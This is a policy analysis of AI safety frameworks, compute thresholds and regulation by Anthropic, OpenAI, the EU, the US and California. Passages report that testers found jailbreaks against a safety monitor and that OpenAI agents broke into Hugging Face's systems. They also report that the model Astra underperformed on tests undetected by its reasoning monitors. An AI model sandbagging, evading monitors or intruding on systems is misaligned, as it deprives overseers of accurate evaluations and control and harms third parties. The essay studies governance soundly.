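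The safeguards had gaps, too. Testers hired to break the monitor found six methods that worked on every sample request. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found another that succeeded on 78% of test requests when allowed 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided the remaining risk was acceptable because such methods take effort to find and the company could still detect and ban people who used them. OpenAI judged both whether the threshold applied and whether its safeguards were good enough.

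### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but described the assessment, which drew partly on a staff survey, as more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case explaining the risks of a model that pursued its own goals. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

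Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under the original version, as quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic commits to do regardless of its competitors from what it only recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, its own commitments include better security research and comprehensive monitoring of its AI development. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that even a state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

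Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. Second, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

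These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic would still delay its most capable models in two cases. It would delay if it had clear evidence that it was ahead and that no competitor would soon catch up. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all competitors at that level had contained the catastrophic risk, and would then wait until it matched them. Neither condition holds in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards.

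The new policy added some checks. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, approved by its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress and the published version omits important information. Anthropic's own officers and directors largely decide whether those conditions are met. In April the company also gave the trust the power to request a review.

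That spring, Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from public release because of its skill at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The decision is hard to count as a success for capability triggers, because none of the four thresholds in the February policy concerns hacking. They cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A revision on April 2 had said that Anthropic could pause or take other measures even where the policy did not require it. The company could use this discretion to respond to a danger its thresholds left out, but outsiders had no published standard for judging whether it was too cautious or when it should release the model.

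### A model above OpenAI's highest threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI's framework committed it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security, as Nolan (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

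OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. Monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

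By September 1 the evidence was much clearer than it had been for any earlier decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The large training run had already restarted on August 28. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

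The delay is some evidence that a company will make real sacrifices when a model reaches its threshold, but OpenAI had reason to tighten its security even without a framework, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but the company cited both the incident and Astra in its own account of the training pause.

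The release also made future findings that a model is below a threshold less certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform in tests, could do so without being caught by the monitors that read its written reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

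### Changes made close to a threshold

A company that writes its own threshold can avoid crossing it by editing the text, which is easier than lowering a model's score. Several edits were conveniently timed. On May 14, 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. The footnote had previously excluded only those working for a state. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Three months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time.

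Other edits changed the thresholds themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. It became a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic said the ability, at the level first described, did not warrant ASL-3. In April 2026, it clarified that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double its pace, and the clarified threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

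The dates and wording of these changes are public, but the reasons for them have to be inferred. People tend to read a clause closely when it is about to apply to them, so honest corrections would also cluster near thresholds. If the companies were mainly trying to escape duties, nearly all of the changes should loosen the rules, but some do not. Anthropic's 2024 revision added a threshold for AI research, and its March 2025 revision added one for helping state weapons programmes. The May 2025 footnote is harder to attribute to better knowledge of what models can do, since it concerned the strength of the safeguards. It might reflect a more realistic view of what the security team could achieve in time. Only internal records could show whether Anthropic chose the standard to fit the launch date.

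Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Another set was not designed to show that the model had the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation. The same policy revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough below the threshold. This lets the company use better tests as methods improve, but also choose the evidence after seeing the results.

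### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. The law had been in force for less than six weeks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research once the model reached High capability in cybersecurity. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

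OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards apply only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the system card on launch day, where it called the existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

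OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that this would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. Whether the company complied therefore depends heavily on whether the clause applied. OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, and relied on the judgement of internal experts and on substitutes, including a benchmark of command-line tasks.

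OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof to two capabilities in the same document. It presumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but presumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. If the company had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. The inconsistency is documented, but it need not reflect bad faith. A regulator could prevent it by specifying who must prove what for each condition in a rule.

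The argument returned in July, after the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that these models had clearly worked alone for long periods, and asked where the safeguards were now. He and other critics thought the models had also reached the Critical level. But Johnston noted that the definition requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels", which left room to argue that the flaws used against Hugging Face were not severe enough. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's question about the rating. In September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, which means it had not given that rating to the models in the attack.

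Both companies now keep the documents that cover their legal duties separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its legal document in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic deals with SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. Keeping the documents separate lets a company promise more than the law requires without adding to its legal risk. It probably also makes a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring, because breaking a promise in the voluntary policy may not breach the document that the state enforces.

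### Did the commitments work?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments when it revised the policy, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But the company could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would mean falling behind. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the highest levels, so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

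Defenders point to what the policies produced before then. Anthropic credits its own policy with the classifiers that block weapons advice, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence, and called the decision a model for other developers. Defenders of the revision itself argue that the companies knew too little when they set the early thresholds. In 2023 nobody knew that models would pass the quick biology tests long before anyone could show that they were dangerous, and keeping a poor threshold has drawbacks too.

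The critics have the stronger case on pausing and the defenders on safeguards, and the difference depends on how burdensome the duty is. Both companies added classifiers and monitoring on the mere possibility of danger, which Anthropic says it did at reasonable cost. But Anthropic cited the same uncertainty as a reason not to commit to stopping training for as long as necessary. The decision rule for false alarms and misses predicts this pattern, since a more burdensome duty needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. Astra is the main exception to this pattern, although the halt was partial and the larger training run resumed within weeks. The companies were weighing their own losses, however, and a regulator would weigh the public's.

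Both companies are moving away from fixed thresholds linked to lists of safeguards. Anthropic now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about its models' risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were reaching its capability levels. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Arguments about risk can include evidence that a single score leaves out, but they also give the company more room to reach the conclusion it wants unless someone independent reviews them.

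The record is weakest on two things a regulator would most need to know, whether companies missed any crossings and whether their policies changed what they did. The companies chose most of the tests, ran them, and decided what to publish, so the record contains only the crossings they announced and the lapses they reported. If a company's tests had missed a crossing, or if it had stopped testing once the score was low enough, its system card would look the same as one for a model below the threshold. The documents also cannot show what the companies would have done without their policies. Anthropic might have built its classifiers anyway, to protect its reputation or to satisfy business customers. Internal drafts, discarded test runs and advice that managers rejected would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

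## Counts and forecasts of models above the compute lines

Compute thresholds have the fullest public record of any trigger because outsiders can estimate a model's compute without the developer's help. That record shows how the effect of a fixed legal threshold changes over time.

### The counts and the forecasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The latest version, from around mid-2025, contains 33 models. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25. There appears to be no newer full count.

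Many of the figures are rough because most developers keep their compute secret. If a developer reports a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knows. When Epoch checked this method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. For eight models on the list, Epoch gives no figure and infers from their quality and their developers' resources that they belong there.

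Two forecasts appeared in spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the size of the largest training run, which grows 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. Epoch counts each new run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, are one entry. A law that counted every version separately would cover more models.

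| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning (90% range) | End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2026 | – | 10 |
| Kumar and Manning (90% range) | End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI (range of scenarios) | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning (90% range) | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
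| Epoch AI (range of scenarios) | 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) |

The forecast for 10^25 was probably about right, since Epoch's count of 33 was already within the range for the end of 2025 with months still to go. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

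The forecasts for 10^26 look too high, because they assumed that the largest runs would keep growing. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor.

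On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. He also said that some had used much less and that outsiders generally overestimate the company's compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, says the 10^26 comparison counts training after the first stage. A reply there notes that the largest Claude models may still be above 10^26.

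A total of 24 or 30 models above 10^26 seems doubtful if a leading developer kept most of a year's releases below that line. The low ends of both ranges could still be right, since other developers have not published comparable figures. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023 and found every true count inside its range, but they had also fitted the method to those years, so the check could not reveal that the trend was about to change.

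### A threshold that moves with the largest model

A law can avoid a growing count of covered models by tying the threshold to the largest model of the day. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and covers any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which an agency could hire staff to handle, although the range runs from 6 to 35. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also argues for a definition that changes with the technology.

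The largest model on Epoch's list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the rule would set the threshold at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates reach that level. GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data, falls short at 3.8 × 10^25. A company can therefore exempt its competitors from the rule's duties by doing one very large training run, even though their models are no safer than before. Competitors also cannot know far ahead where the threshold will be, and the regulator needs a reliable compute figure for the largest run, a figure the developer may want to keep secret.

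The more serious objection is that a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when somebody builds a stronger model. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold tied to that run does too. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability also halves each year, the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows about ninefold a year. A moving threshold suits duties meant for the leading developers, such as reporting on new risks, but it is a poor way to control a known danger. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

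### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose experts think a dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations with present methods, and a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 to leave a tenfold safety margin. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, the dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.25 × 10^26 after three. The time until the margin is gone is

t = log(m) / log(g),

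where m is the margin and g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. With m = 10 and g = 2, it is 3.3 years. After that, a developer can build the dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

Halving may be too slow an assumption. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenfold margin is gone | Compute needed after two years |
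|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 years 4 months | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Threefold | 2 years 1 month | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |

A hundredfold margin would last twice as long as a tenfold one, but it would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which 33 models exceeded in mid-2025, compared with two for 10^26. The 10^26 threshold comes from a US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. Even if the compute needed for a given ability halved only once a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026.

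Distillation trains a small model on a large one's answers so that it gains some of the large one's ability. Like more efficient training, this makes compute a less reliable guide to ability. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that New York's bill, as it stood in October 2025, covered smaller models distilled from large ones. California's definition doesn't mention distillation.

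Developers also improve a model after pretraining. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet improvements made after pretraining could raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers have since used much more compute at this stage. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training.

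Finally, a finished model can do more if it gets more computing time for each task, as tests in hacking and mathematics with higher token limits showed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to this use of compute.

Some developers have proposed measuring something closer to ability than compute is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss would reflect a more efficient training method, because the model would predict text better for the same compute. But Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches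 models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would miss much of what has recently made models more capable.

### What counts as training

Compute is easy to add up once everyone agrees on what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argued that the known statistical relationship between compute and ability is based on pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little, and that developers would have to recalculate after every small change. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since GPT-5. The EU's Recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. California's definition covers later training too.

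The choice can decide whether a law applies. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and another 14% on later stages, the total is 1.03 × 10^26. The model is then below the threshold by Heim and Koessler's method and above it by California's. When compute was growing fourfold a year, Heim and Koessler could reasonably say that the exact method was not critical, because the next model would cross the threshold anyway. The method matters more if developers can stay below the same threshold for several generations of models.

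A model's total also depends on whether experiments count. Epoch's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only each model's final training run. If it included experiments, GPT-5's total would probably exceed GPT-4.5's. California's definition refers to the original run and later modifications, so a developer could reasonably leave out failed runs and small trials. A less scrupulous developer could use the same wording to label part of the real training as research. A developer could also split or disperse a run so that no single total looks large.

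Modified models are even harder to count. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. California's law, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10^26 threshold. On a literal reading, neither company qualifies, because the first used slightly less than 10^26 operations and the second used only a tenth of that. Kumar and Manning note that the EU rules could also apply to companies that modify others' models, which would make the true number of covered models higher than their forecast. Epoch expected the EU to leave fine-tuned versions out of the count unless they significantly changed the risk.

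### Whether developers stay just below

If developers were avoiding compute thresholds, their models would cluster just under 10^25 or 10^26. There is no good public evidence of such a cluster, but the available data could hardly show one. Epoch's list leaves out models that are clearly below the threshold, and an average estimation error of 2.2-fold is enough to hide the difference between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25. For example, Inflection said its 2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch's figures, but Epoch lists it at 10^25 because it outperforms the company's previous model.

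Six models on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so at least some developers seem to have gone slightly over the line without concern. But the list ends at about the time the EU's duties began, in August 2025, and most of the developers on it had little reason yet to stay under the line.

Anthropic's disclosure is not a sign of avoidance either. Some of its models were far below 10^26, and a developer that wanted only to escape the rule would have no reason to give up that much compute. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold Anthropic recommends to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Saving money is reason enough to train efficiently. To detect a real cluster, a regulator would need developers' exact logs, including those for models below the threshold.

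### The dispute over compute thresholds

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball's central argument is that compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce even without a legal reason. He contrasts this with American banking law, which regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold. That also distorts behaviour, but companies generally want to grow. A compute threshold rewards companies for using less compute, which they already want to do, so Ball expects it to quickly stop tracking the danger.

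He sees two ways to maintain such a threshold and rejects both. If governments keep raising it, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same ability with less compute. If governments leave it unchanged, it will eventually bring much of the industry under oversight. He would use compute thresholds for reporting requirements at most, and rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards for the rest.

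Defenders of compute thresholds say critics overlook what would replace them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a cheap filter, a government would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no risk. Many start-ups, unlike the largest companies, could not afford these tests. Other filters, such as the number of users, work only after release. Compute is known early and tracks a developer's budget, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small firms. The article also argues that secret training is unlikely to be a problem, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is a fair answer to the worry about outright concealment, but it doesn't cover developers that choose a favourable accounting method, which they can do without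 lying.

Heim and Koessler defend a more limited role for compute thresholds. They argue that compute should decide which developers must notify the regulator and examine their models more closely, and that capability tests should then largely determine the safeguards. They accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but they also give reasons to raise it, for instance if models above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers.

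On the evidence since 2024, Ball was right that efficiency would undermine the thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relied on the observation that the most advanced language models consistently had the most training compute, but Anthropic's figures show that frontier models no longer need to pass 10^26. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Ball also expected a fixed 10^26 threshold to cover much of the industry, which has not happened so far.

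The defenders' argument about cost still holds, and it favours a low threshold with light duties. Later tests will clear the harmless models that a first filter flags, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. Whether 10^25 is too low therefore depends largely on what a developer has to do once a model passes it.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the burden would be too heavy. In October 2026 he objected to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat models above 10^25 FLOPs as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes'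 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's statement four days later undercut that comparison, at least for most of Anthropic's models. The statement came six months after California stopped accepting comments for its first yearly review of the 10^26 definition.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball later proposed a third approach with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argues for regulating the companies that develop the most powerful models. A law could identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development, for example. Many of the dangers depend on how a company works, including how well it protects its models' weights and how its staff use unreleased models, and a rule about individual models affects these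 practices only indirectly.

A company-size threshold also avoids most of the accounting problems, because it doesn't matter whether one run used 9 × 10^25 operations or slightly more than 10^26. A large company remains covered even if it adopts a more efficient training method. If Ball's earlier comparison is right, companies also have less incentive to avoid the threshold, since few would stay small to get lighter regulation, although some firms in other industries do.

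A threshold based on a company's revenue or research spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model, and more efficient training makes such companies more likely. If the compute needed for an ability halves each year, a training run that costs $200 million today will cost about $20 million in a little over three years, even if chips get no cheaper. A start-up with almost no revenue might raise that much from investors. A threshold on research spending would cover the start-up sooner than one on revenue, but would still miss it if the run was its only large expense.

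The state laws combine the two thresholds, which leaves both gaps open. A company with billions in revenue has no duties if all its models stay below 10^26, and a start-up that passes 10^26 has only the lighter duties. Anthropic's proposal narrows the first gap by lowering the compute threshold for large developers. A legislature could close more of both gaps by letting either threshold trigger the duties. A large AI developer would then have to assess its most capable models regardless of their compute, and a small one would have to do the same after a very large training run. This would still miss a small company that reached a dangerous capability with little compute, unless the regulator could also designate a model based on evidence of its capabilities, as the European Commission can.

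## Case histories of rules set early, late or withdrawn

An AI rule comes too early if legislators commit to a test before anyone knows what to measure, or if it burdens models that turn out to be harmless. It comes too late if people are already using the dangerous capability when the rule takes effect. The EU's AI law contains both mistakes, in different chapters.

A case history can show how long a rule took and which models it covered on its first day, but not what would have happened without it. The rarity of disasters makes a rule's effect even harder to judge. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is then 96% with the law and 92% without it, so four such years are almost no evidence that a law worked, or that a governor was right to veto it.

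### The EU AI Act changes its target

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, so a program that ranked job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, because the same model could rank applicants, write spam or explain chemistry. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", as CSIS puts it. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 operations, only in the final talks that December.

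Leicht treats the Act as a warning about regulating a technology that is still changing. Soon after negotiators settled on training compute and pre-release duties, developers began getting large gains from compute used when running models, and updating their models continually. The EU had to adjust again, this time through a code of practice.

The EU AI Act was late by its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts above that threshold, in March 2023. The duties for such models began in August 2025, when Epoch already counted 33 of them, and developers of models already on the market got until August 2027 to comply. The delay looks much shorter if it is measured from when the danger became plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their strongest biological safeguards, as a precaution, in May and July 2025. If those decisions roughly mark that point, the EU's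 duties arrived within three months of it. The timing was mostly luck, since nobody negotiating the Act in 2023 could have known when the danger would become plausible.

The older part of the Act, on uses such as hiring and lending, had the opposite problem. Its duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards bodies fell behind on the technical standards that companies were to use to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and the EU has since postponed them. The delay spares companies some guesswork about how to comply, but job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection from systems that employers and banks already use.

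### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mainly required companies to report information. A company developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests to the government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order's two main sets of requirements, on AI developers and on cloud companies, as small compared with what the Trump administration has assembled.

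President Trump had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and did so on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and as far as the public record shows, no model had crossed 10^26 in that time. The first model on Epoch's list to cross that threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month.

Cost is a weak reason to call such a rule premature, since it required only reports from very few companies. The order was withdrawn just as its threshold was about to matter. If it had stayed in force, officials might have learned about dangerous hacking ability before Anthropic announced it in 2026. But most of Anthropic's models that year used less than 10^26 operations, so the reports could also have missed it.

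### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to get a yearly outside audit.

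Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote in his veto message that a threshold based on cost and scale "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

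Later evidence supports Newsom's first objection. Leicht wrote in 2025 that SB 1047 would already have struggled to classify the leading models, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 are stronger evidence of the problem. Acting on his second objection would move regulation back toward the EU's 2021 draft, which regulated uses and had no good way to regulate a model with thousands of them. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

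After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and added the revenue test for its fuller duties. The large change was in the duties themselves, since SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no outside audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The decision rule for false alarms and misses supports these lighter duties, but they don't address the false sense of security that comes from the models the threshold leaves out.

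SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the veto delayed regulation by about a year. During that year, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to several models under their own policies, and no known catastrophe followed, so the delay may have done little harm. But a law with penalties might have made other developers test more carefully, and their models may have crossed thresholds nobody was checking.

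### The order of June 2026

After Anthropic withheld its model Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skill, officials drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with such models before release. President Trump called off a planned signing in late May over worries that the draft was too burdensome, then signed a version on June 2 that shortened the period to 30 days.

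*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model still in development is covered. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence.

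The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On June 12, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress says this amounts to licensing, and argues that an administration with a record of punishing its critics should not hold such power alone.

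The export controls rest on a power that is separate from the trigger and has no published capability threshold. If officials can use it to stop a release whatever the test result, a developer gains less by gaming the test, but passing also gives it less protection.

The agencies finished the framework for developers by the August deadline, and the White House went through it with selected companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It is also unclear how this definition fits with the NSA's threshold, since a model could be well past a fixed level of hacking skill and no longer be state of the art.

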